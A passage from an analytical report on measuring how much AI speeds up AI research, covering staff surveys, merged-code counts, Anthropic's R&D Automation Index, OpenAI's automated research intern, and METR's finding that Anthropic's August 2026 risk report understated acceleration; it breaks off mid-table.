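Answers to the value questions were also inconsistent with one another. METR had designed the question about months and the question about fractions to give roughly the same answer, and was surprised by the gap between them. It expected more people to say that they would need many copies, because work is hard to split among people, but the answers did not clearly show this. Individual respondents were moderately consistent across the questions. METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for suspicious answers. Most of its main results did not depend on how strictly it filtered respondents, but the median speed estimate did.

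Consistent answers can still be wrong, and METR had no timed work to compare these with, so it could do little to test whether they were accurate. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have learned from METR's 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. Their tasks may also differ from other people's, or leave them less room to switch to the work that AI does best. METR leaned weakly toward thinking its staff were more accurate than other respondents.

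METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. One person did appear to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven people are too few to measure how much others exaggerate, but none of the cases METR could check supported a tenfold gain in value.

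People who answered the survey may differ from those who did not. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70 percent of participants an average of $200 each. The survey was long, and some participants complained of fatigue. People with unusual views on AI or a strong interest in it may have been more willing to finish.

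METR tried to check the answers against how much people valued the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for one month, which seems consistent with a substantial gain. METR considers this weak evidence. Some people offered more than their entire estimated pay, and Claude Opus 4.6 had estimated the salaries. Employees' willingness to pay is also a poor measure of the tools' value, which mostly goes to the employer. METR would like to ask the question again with a real chance that participants lose AI access for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

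The survey's respondents recalled a median value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, put it at two in March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. The 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in METR's 2025 trial expected before they started, though those developers turned out to work more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so the survey's respondents may have been right about themselves. But if the trial's developers had been surveyed in March 2025, they would probably have reported a gain of about 30 percent too, and no one could have told from their answers that they were working more slowly.

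METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, define the question carefully, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. Managers may see whether an employee's projects finish sooner, which the employee can only guess by imagining the same month without AI. But managers would still be judging individuals, and METR regards even an accurate estimate of value uplift as only a proxy for how much AI speeds up a company's progress, because a company can also change how it organizes its work and run agents that do research without a person directing each task.

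## Counts of merged code, and what they say about finished work

Counts of merged code come from records, whereas the poll on Mythos Preview relied on what 130 people believed about their own work. In the June 2026 report that described the poll, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also said that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

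Anthropic measures the eightfold increase against 2021–2025 in its introduction but against 2024 in its main text. The 2024 baseline is safer, because Anthropic's chart shows output per person holding steady from 2021 to 2024 and rising only from 2025. Output reached 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. These are averages over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very prolific people could account for much of the rise.

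Google reports a similar share. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026; human developers reviewed it. Google also reported that agents and developers completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such time figures "pretty impossible to fact-check."

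AI can write a growing share of the code without developers producing more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. If people had kept writing as much by hand, a 29 percent share would have meant about 41 percent more code. Most of the AI's code therefore seems to have replaced code that people would have written anyway. Anthropic's figure for the volume of code is more informative than its figure for AI's share because it at least measures an increase.

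### What inflates the counts

Anthropic's two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the 800, the remaining 160 lines are 60 percent more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be typing more than they used to. Anthropic explains that its system for crediting code to Claude has gaps, and that the uncredited lines include auto-generated files that nobody typed. Claude's true share is therefore probably above 80 percent.

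The share also depends on which code the company counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was already writing 90 percent of the company's code. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines, but closer to 90 percent of all useful code, including scripts that someone ran only once. The later figure of 80 percent therefore looks like a decline from Amodei's 90 percent, although the share of merged code had risen.

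Outsiders have to identify AI-written code by the traces AI tools leave behind, so they miss any that carries no trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found traceable AI use in 17 percent of them by the end of its study period. Its detection methods flagged nothing in early 2024, before agents were in use, so false alarms are probably rare and the 17 percent is best read as a minimum.

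Line counts are also higher for longer code, and models often write more comments and tests than a person would for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. That range is wide, and the AI tools were from early 2025.

When code takes less effort to produce, people tend to write things they would once have skipped, and company targets may add to this. Meta aims to match Google's share by mid-2026, according to Semafor. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

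### Kwa's conversion from code to research

Thomas Kwa's estimate that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive starts from the eightfold figure. He asked how much more research people can do if they produce eight times as much code but get no faster at anything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest version of his model is:

R = C^0.5 × N^0.5

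R is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. The exponents reflect his assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If C is 8 and N is 1, R is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This version fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is close to zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. When σ is high, a researcher can largely make up for less thinking by running more code. Kwa's general model covers the whole range:

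U = (0.5 × u^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

M = u^σ × U^(1−σ)

U is the researcher's overall uplift, u is how many times faster AI makes coding, and M is the rise in code, here 8. The simple version sets σ to 1. The table gives the solutions to the equations for three values of σ.

| σ | Speed of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.74 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
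| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is no use without other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so merging eight times as much code takes an enormous speed-up, which frees many hours for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and that their coding speed-up is less than 23-fold, which would put σ above 0.5.

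The estimate is much more sensitive to the size of the eightfold rise in code. If half of the new code is padding or worthless, the real rise is fourfold and the uplift falls to 2. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, suggested to Kwa that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. The real rise would then be 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6.

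Kwa replies that padding cannot explain most of the rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier. This is a good argument about code length, but the amount of low-value code could keep growing as models make it easier to produce. Kwa's model accounts for some of that growth by giving extra code diminishing value, but it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. The developers in METR's first trial didn't do this, because they used AI on tasks where it slowed them down.

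One reader of Kwa's post thought most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code, which can win customers without speeding up research. Another, who builds software with agents, said the main bottleneck was now product ideas. The team could test more of them but found good ones about as often as before. A reader also suggested having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then comparing how much was left. Anthropic could do this with its own code, but the comparison would measure only padding, not whether the remaining code was worth writing.

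### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company that made a code count its official goal. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of the developers' AI use.

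The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is plausible because output was flat before people adopted AI.

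The main estimate in He et al. is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Only about 12 percentage points came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent gain could be due to chance. The researchers think those methods miss part of an effect that grows over time. But their main estimate may be too high, because people who write a lot of code also accumulate a lot of AI use.

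The target doesn't seem to have produced the gain by itself. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work to raise the count. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. New features and bug fixes both grew faster than pull requests overall, although He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in AI code.

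Merged pull requests also became weaker evidence of finished work. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. By the end, automated AI reviews covered 84 percent. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it cannot rule out defects that nobody had found yet. Anthropic also runs an automated Claude reviewer on its production code, and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

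Like an AI laboratory, this company gave its developers generous budgets and leading coding agents, and pushed them hard to use the agents. AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12 percent gain in older ones could be due to chance. A laboratory's researchers often write new code, so their gain may be closer to 44 percent. But the company's developers were building customer-support software, and a doubling of their pull requests is weak evidence about researchers who must wait for computing power to test each idea.

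### From lines of code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, follows code through to released software. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its coding tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. Each developer who adopted an AI tool is paired with a similarly active one who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier, when undetected use of such tools was less common. The paper then compares how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

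The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of the developer's earlier output. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents edit files while the developer supervises. The last column adds agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
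| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The gains are smaller on measures closer to finished software. People may adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Both showed a burst of activity that soon faded. The lasting effect on commits was roughly zero for one and 23 percent for the other, compared with 109 percent for interactive agents.

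Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. Their best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. On that estimate, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent. Agents did better than this model predicts for a tool that only writes code, probably because they also help with later stages.

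More software did not lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly as many ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not increase either. The new apps may be worse, or users may have limited attention, and the data fit either explanation.

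These results help check Kwa's conversion. Interactive agents increased these developers' lines of code 8.4-fold, nearly the same as the rise at Anthropic, and his simple model would convert that increase to an uplift of 2.9. Yet the developers submitted only 1.7 times as many pull requests and made 1.2 times as many releases. If Kwa's σ were 0.25, Anthropic's staff would have to code about 270 times as fast, and spend only 1.5 percent of their time on it, to produce their increase in code. Either code and other work substitute for each other more easily in AI research than in public software, or much of the new code at Anthropic adds little.

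The comparison is loose because Demirer and colleagues' elasticity describes stages of software production, not the parts of a researcher's job. A release can also contain more than it used to. The data leave out companies' internal software, which is most of what a laboratory writes, and many of the developers work on public projects only occasionally. Agents raised commits by 62 percent for the most active quarter of developers and by 217 percent for the least active, so laboratory staff may gain less than average. Laboratories have no equivalent of app-store downloads. Their nearest thing to a finished product is a better model, or an experiment whose result changes what the company trains next.

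### What a jump in code can flag, and how soon

The two outside studies disagree about how quickly a better model leads to more code. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These early adopters' gain in commits fell and then leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply within weeks of the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By contrast, He and colleagues saw growth over many months and couldn't tie it to particular models. In their test, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

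Anthropic's own figures suggest that output responds quickly to a new model. Output per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when staff gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have seen this increase in its records by April, when it judged that Mythos Preview could not dramatically accelerate research. The public learned of the increase in June. Spending on AI tools can grow even more than code output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code spending per developer rose twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times.

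A jump like Anthropic's is good evidence that staff have found a model able to take over more of their coding, but weak evidence that research has sped up. The developers Demirer and colleagues studied had a similar jump and released only 20 percent more software. Code output is also rising fast almost everywhere. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, or roughly 14 billion a year.

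There is also no agreed level of merged code that should cause alarm. In Kwa's simple model, the rise in code is the square of the researcher uplift. An uplift of 3.5, at which he expects the pace of research to double, would mean merging 12 times as much code as in 2024. Redwood's figure of 5.3 would mean 28 times as much, and Anthropic's figure of 40, 1,600 times. If output per person kept growing as it did between the first and second quarters of 2026, it would pass 12 times the 2024 level by the end of the year and 28 times in mid-2027. If half of the new code is worthless, each of these thresholds doubles.

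A flat count of merged code would not rule out acceleration, since a model that helps people drop bad ideas early reduces the code they write. The count also leaves out scripts that people run once and delete, which can be an important part of an experiment. To detect this kind of help, a company has to look at who directs the work, as Anthropic tried to do in September 2026 with an index of the research that Claude leads.

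## Two September 2026 measures of research done by AI, at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Eleven days later, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Both companies had AI models read records of their staff's work and judge what AI had contributed. Neither measure relies on staff remembering how fast they worked or goes up when people write longer code. But both depend on the judgment of the model that reads the records, and Anthropic's also depends on how the company adds up very different kinds of work.

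### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic took about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

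The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It had divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 on how far current models automate it. It called the task list a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming.

| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 and AL2 | Lesser forms of assistance |
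| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement |

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found none at AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

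News reports often made the result sound stronger. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but Anthropic measured who leads the work, not how fast it gets done. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek summary of a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies, reported that Anthropic's systems "completed" 26 percent of the research with only general oversight. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task, but not necessarily all of it.

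### What a different rater would find

AL3 and AL4 are hard to tell apart because a rater has to decide whether Claude did "large parts" of a task or "most" of it, and whether the person directed it closely or only supervised. If a second rater moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the 26 percent would become about 32 percent. Moving one in ten AL4 tasks down instead would make it about 23 percent. Disagreements about AL3 change the figure more because more of the work is rated AL3.

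A rater can miss tasks that Claude led and can also credit Claude with leading tasks that it did not. Let t be the true share of tasks that Claude leads, s the proportion of those that the rater recognizes, and f the proportion of all other tasks that the rater wrongly places at AL4. The measured share, m, is:

m = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the rater recognizes 90 percent of the tasks that Claude leads. If it also wrongly labels 10 percent of the other tasks as led by Claude, a measured share of 26 percent means a true share of 20 percent. If it wrongly labels 20 percent of them, the true share is about 9 percent.

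The February result is evidence that the rater has not always wrongly promoted 10 percent of tasks to AL4. At that error rate, Anthropic would have reported about 10 percent in February even if Claude had led nothing, but it reported less than 1 percent. The error rate could still have risen since then, because tasks are easier to rate when they fall well short of AL4. That may have been true of most tasks in February, but by August about two-thirds of the work was one level below AL4.

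Using a second Claude model as the judge offers limited protection, because the two models may make the same mistakes. The records could also mislead both models. An agent's actions leave a detailed log, but a conversation in which two researchers agree on what to try may go unrecorded, so Claude could appear to have led work that people had planned. Anthropic could check the judge's ratings by asking the researchers who did the tasks to rate a sample, or by giving the same records to another company's model.

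Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish such metrics regularly. If Anthropic used its newest model as the judge each time, the index could also rise because the new judge gave higher ratings to the same work. Rating old records again with the new judge would show how much of the rise came from the change of judge.

### What a different weighting would do

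Anthropic also has to decide how much each task counts. If it weighted the 378 most specific categories equally, 26 percent would be about 98 categories. But a category such as choosing the next large training run contains few tasks and affects everything else, while fixing failed jobs may involve thousands of tasks of little consequence.

Suppose that Claude leads 26 percent of tasks when each counts equally, and let r be the average weight of those tasks compared with the others. The weighted share is then:

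0.26r / (0.26r + 0.74)

| Weight of a task that Claude leads, compared with other tasks | Share that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 8% |
| One half | 15% |
| Equal | 26% |
| Double | 41% |
| Four times | 58% |

If tasks are weighted by the time they would take a person, the share is probably lower than 26 percent, because agents do better on shorter tasks in OpenAI's data. If they are weighted by the computing power that agents use, the share is probably higher. Weighting by the hours staff now spend would perversely shrink Claude's measured role as it saved more time. If supervising Claude takes a tenth of the time that doing the task would, the tasks it leads get one-tenth of the weight, and the share falls to about 3 percent.

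The measured share of Anthropic's AI research that goes to safety can depend heavily on what is counted. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the computing power for the part of that research driven by AI.

Another problem is that the task list dates from July. By then, staff were probably using agents for work that nobody would have bothered to do in February, and agents are likely to lead much of it. Including that work raises the August share, even though the agents aren't replacing anything people used to do. A list drawn from February's records would leave that work out, but it would also miss new work that turned out to matter.

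### OpenAI's automated research intern

In fall 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, so a system that finishes some three-day tasks with frequent help could qualify.

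Most of the post's measurements describe activity. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day. Agents' total running time was below human working time until June, but had since reached 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours watching a training run adds a full workday to the total, even if a person would have looked at it for ten minutes.

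The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost, which shows that overall activity can stay high while a company holds back work on its best model.

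The decline in requests for help is better evidence that agents were useful. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance declined during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Researchers had little reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting answers elsewhere, and a company is unlikely to distort a measure like this by chasing a target.

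OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at each task, and measured difficulty by an estimate of how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This means agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, and fewer than 30 percent if their overall success rate on them was 60 percent.

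These interventions fit OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction. They also don't cancel out the time saved. A researcher who spends 40 minutes instructing, correcting and checking an agent on a six-hour task still spends only a ninth of the time the task would otherwise take. But tasks of four to eight hours are well short of "a few days," and OpenAI's post gave no success rate for tasks that long.

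OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If the classifier found 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 uncertain cases among 100 tasks, the reported success rate would be 67 percent, but the real one could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The bias could go in either direction, because a researcher may say nothing after giving up on an agent or after taking the finished work and moving on.

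### Naam's reading of the success rates

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* bases its case against benchmarks on OpenAI's September chart. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the whole period.

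Benchmarks suggest far longer time horizons. Naam used a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five extra points on ECI, Epoch AI's capabilities index. On that basis, he expected GPT-5.6 Sol to have a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the one measured at OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, had projected about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times the OpenAI figure.

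In November, after OpenAI had updated its data, Naam estimated the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes, adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimated about nine minutes for Google, which had released a similar chart. He could not repeat the analysis for Anthropic and criticized the company for publishing less detail than OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR bases its horizons on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce his November gap between the benchmark projection and OpenAI's real tasks from 33-fold to about threefold.

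The choice of an 80 percent success rate matters even more. OpenAI's November report gives unaided success rates for two groups of tasks, which is enough for a rough estimate of how the horizon changed. Assume that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the task length, and a and b are constants that depend on the month. The table places the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

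| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam's reading, while the 50 percent horizon became about 2.6 times as long. The calculation extends a line through only two points, and the 80 percent figures are far outside the range of the data, so their agreement with Naam's estimate may be partly luck. The published success rates on longer tasks at least doubled, which the 80 percent horizon barely reflects.

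The horizon could stay short if some tasks fail for reasons that better models can't fix. If one in ten requests is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, however short. Naam adjusted for this and found that it did not change his overall conclusions much.

Researchers also change what they delegate. Suppose in January they give agents only easy tasks, and the agents succeed at 80 percent of them. By July, half the tasks are harder ones of the same length. If the agents succeed at 95 percent of the easy tasks and 65 percent of the hard ones, the overall rate is still 80 percent, although the agents have improved.

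A change in the mix of tasks can also make the agents appear to have improved more than they have. In the November report, OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from researchers choosing different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing inference code (25 percent). If a workload consisted of only these two tasks, increasing monitoring from a fifth to half of it would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 52 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data show that monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January.

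Naam's finding is stronger evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At March's 23 percent success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, a speed-up of only 1.07 times. At October's 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. An agent that fails more than half the time would therefore still save the researcher time, as long as its failures are easy to notice.

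OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents despite their failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is a small poll about a hypothetical choice, and the answers may reflect convenience as well as speed.

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he mainly argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Even if he is right, AI could double a company's rate of progress, which is the level that concerns Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in about three years. If Patel is right, a short horizon in October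 would be a poor guide to the following year. But Naam expects faster progress in mathematics because proofs are easier to check than most research results.

### Whether the measures would move before a speed-up

The share of work that Claude leads can rise only after staff trust it enough to step back. The increase probably comes after Claude becomes capable of the work, but before the extra research produces a better model. The share can also rise without research speeding up, if Claude is leading work that nobody needed.

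A large speed-up could also come before the share of work led by Claude rises. In February, when Claude led less than 1 percent of the work, the median employee in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 already reported a doubling of productivity, and the company was merging several times as much code per person as in 2024. If 64 percent of the work were at AL3 and took half as long as it used to, while the rest was unchanged, the whole would go about 1.5 times as fast, even if Claude led none of it. To detect such a speed-up, Anthropic would have to track the share of work at AL3 or above and measure how much time Claude saves on it.

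The index can also jump when progress is steady, because it counts only tasks that have passed a threshold. Suppose AI involvement varies across tasks along a bell curve. For the share above AL4 to rise from 1 to 26 percent, the curve has to shift by about 1.7 standard deviations. The same shift over the next six months would raise the share to about 85 percent. The index would gain 59 points instead of 25, even though AI involvement had increased at the same rate.

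Rating logs can help a company find a capability it missed, because it can apply the same method to old records. Anthropic compiled its task list from July's work, so it must have estimated February's share afterward. It could estimate the share for each month in the same way and compare the results with the dates on which it judged its models to be below a threshold. Staff surveys cannot recover earlier opinions this way, because people's memories change.

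Spending on agents should rise first, then OpenAI's success rates on real tasks at about the same time as any gain in speed, and then the rate at which new models improve. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update, the agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold from May to October. On OpenAI's internal version of ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

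That difference is too small to show that research had doubled in speed, but it doesn't rule out a recent doubling. If OpenAI's models had improved at 14 points a year for ten months and then at 28 points a year for four, the average over the fourteen months would be only 18 points a year. The average mostly covers the period before agents did much of the work, so a later speedup would hardly change it.

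OpenAI also asked researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are a sign of movement toward AI that chooses research directions, but they rely on a few people's recollections after the model was finished.

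The September figures had been public for about two months when METR's November report on Anthropic led many forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that they should have made many of those changes to their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace. The evidence was available, but the September measures covered who did the work and how often agents succeeded, and neither company had shown how much this sped up its models' improvement.

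## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's later finding on the same models

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its policy calls for stronger precautions when the rate of progress doubles, so the company was reporting that it was below that threshold. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded on November 5 that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. This is the closest any case has come to later evidence revealing a missed capability. But the evidence METR could publish is mostly benchmark scores, and Anthropic's own analysts had suspected in August that they might be over the threshold.

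### What Anthropic published and what it kept private

The August report was Anthropic's second risk report and covered February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is commentary written the day after the report came out, reports that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

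METR also received a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

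METR's complaint is fair. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, while the interval around METR's own later estimate runs from about 20 percent below the central value to almost 50 percent above it. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was literally true of its central estimate but left out the company's view that the opposite was plausible, so a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

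Anthropic gave numbers in the system cards of models it released in the following weeks. The table lists these numbers alongside the August statements and METR's later estimates.

| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2; one indicator implies 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
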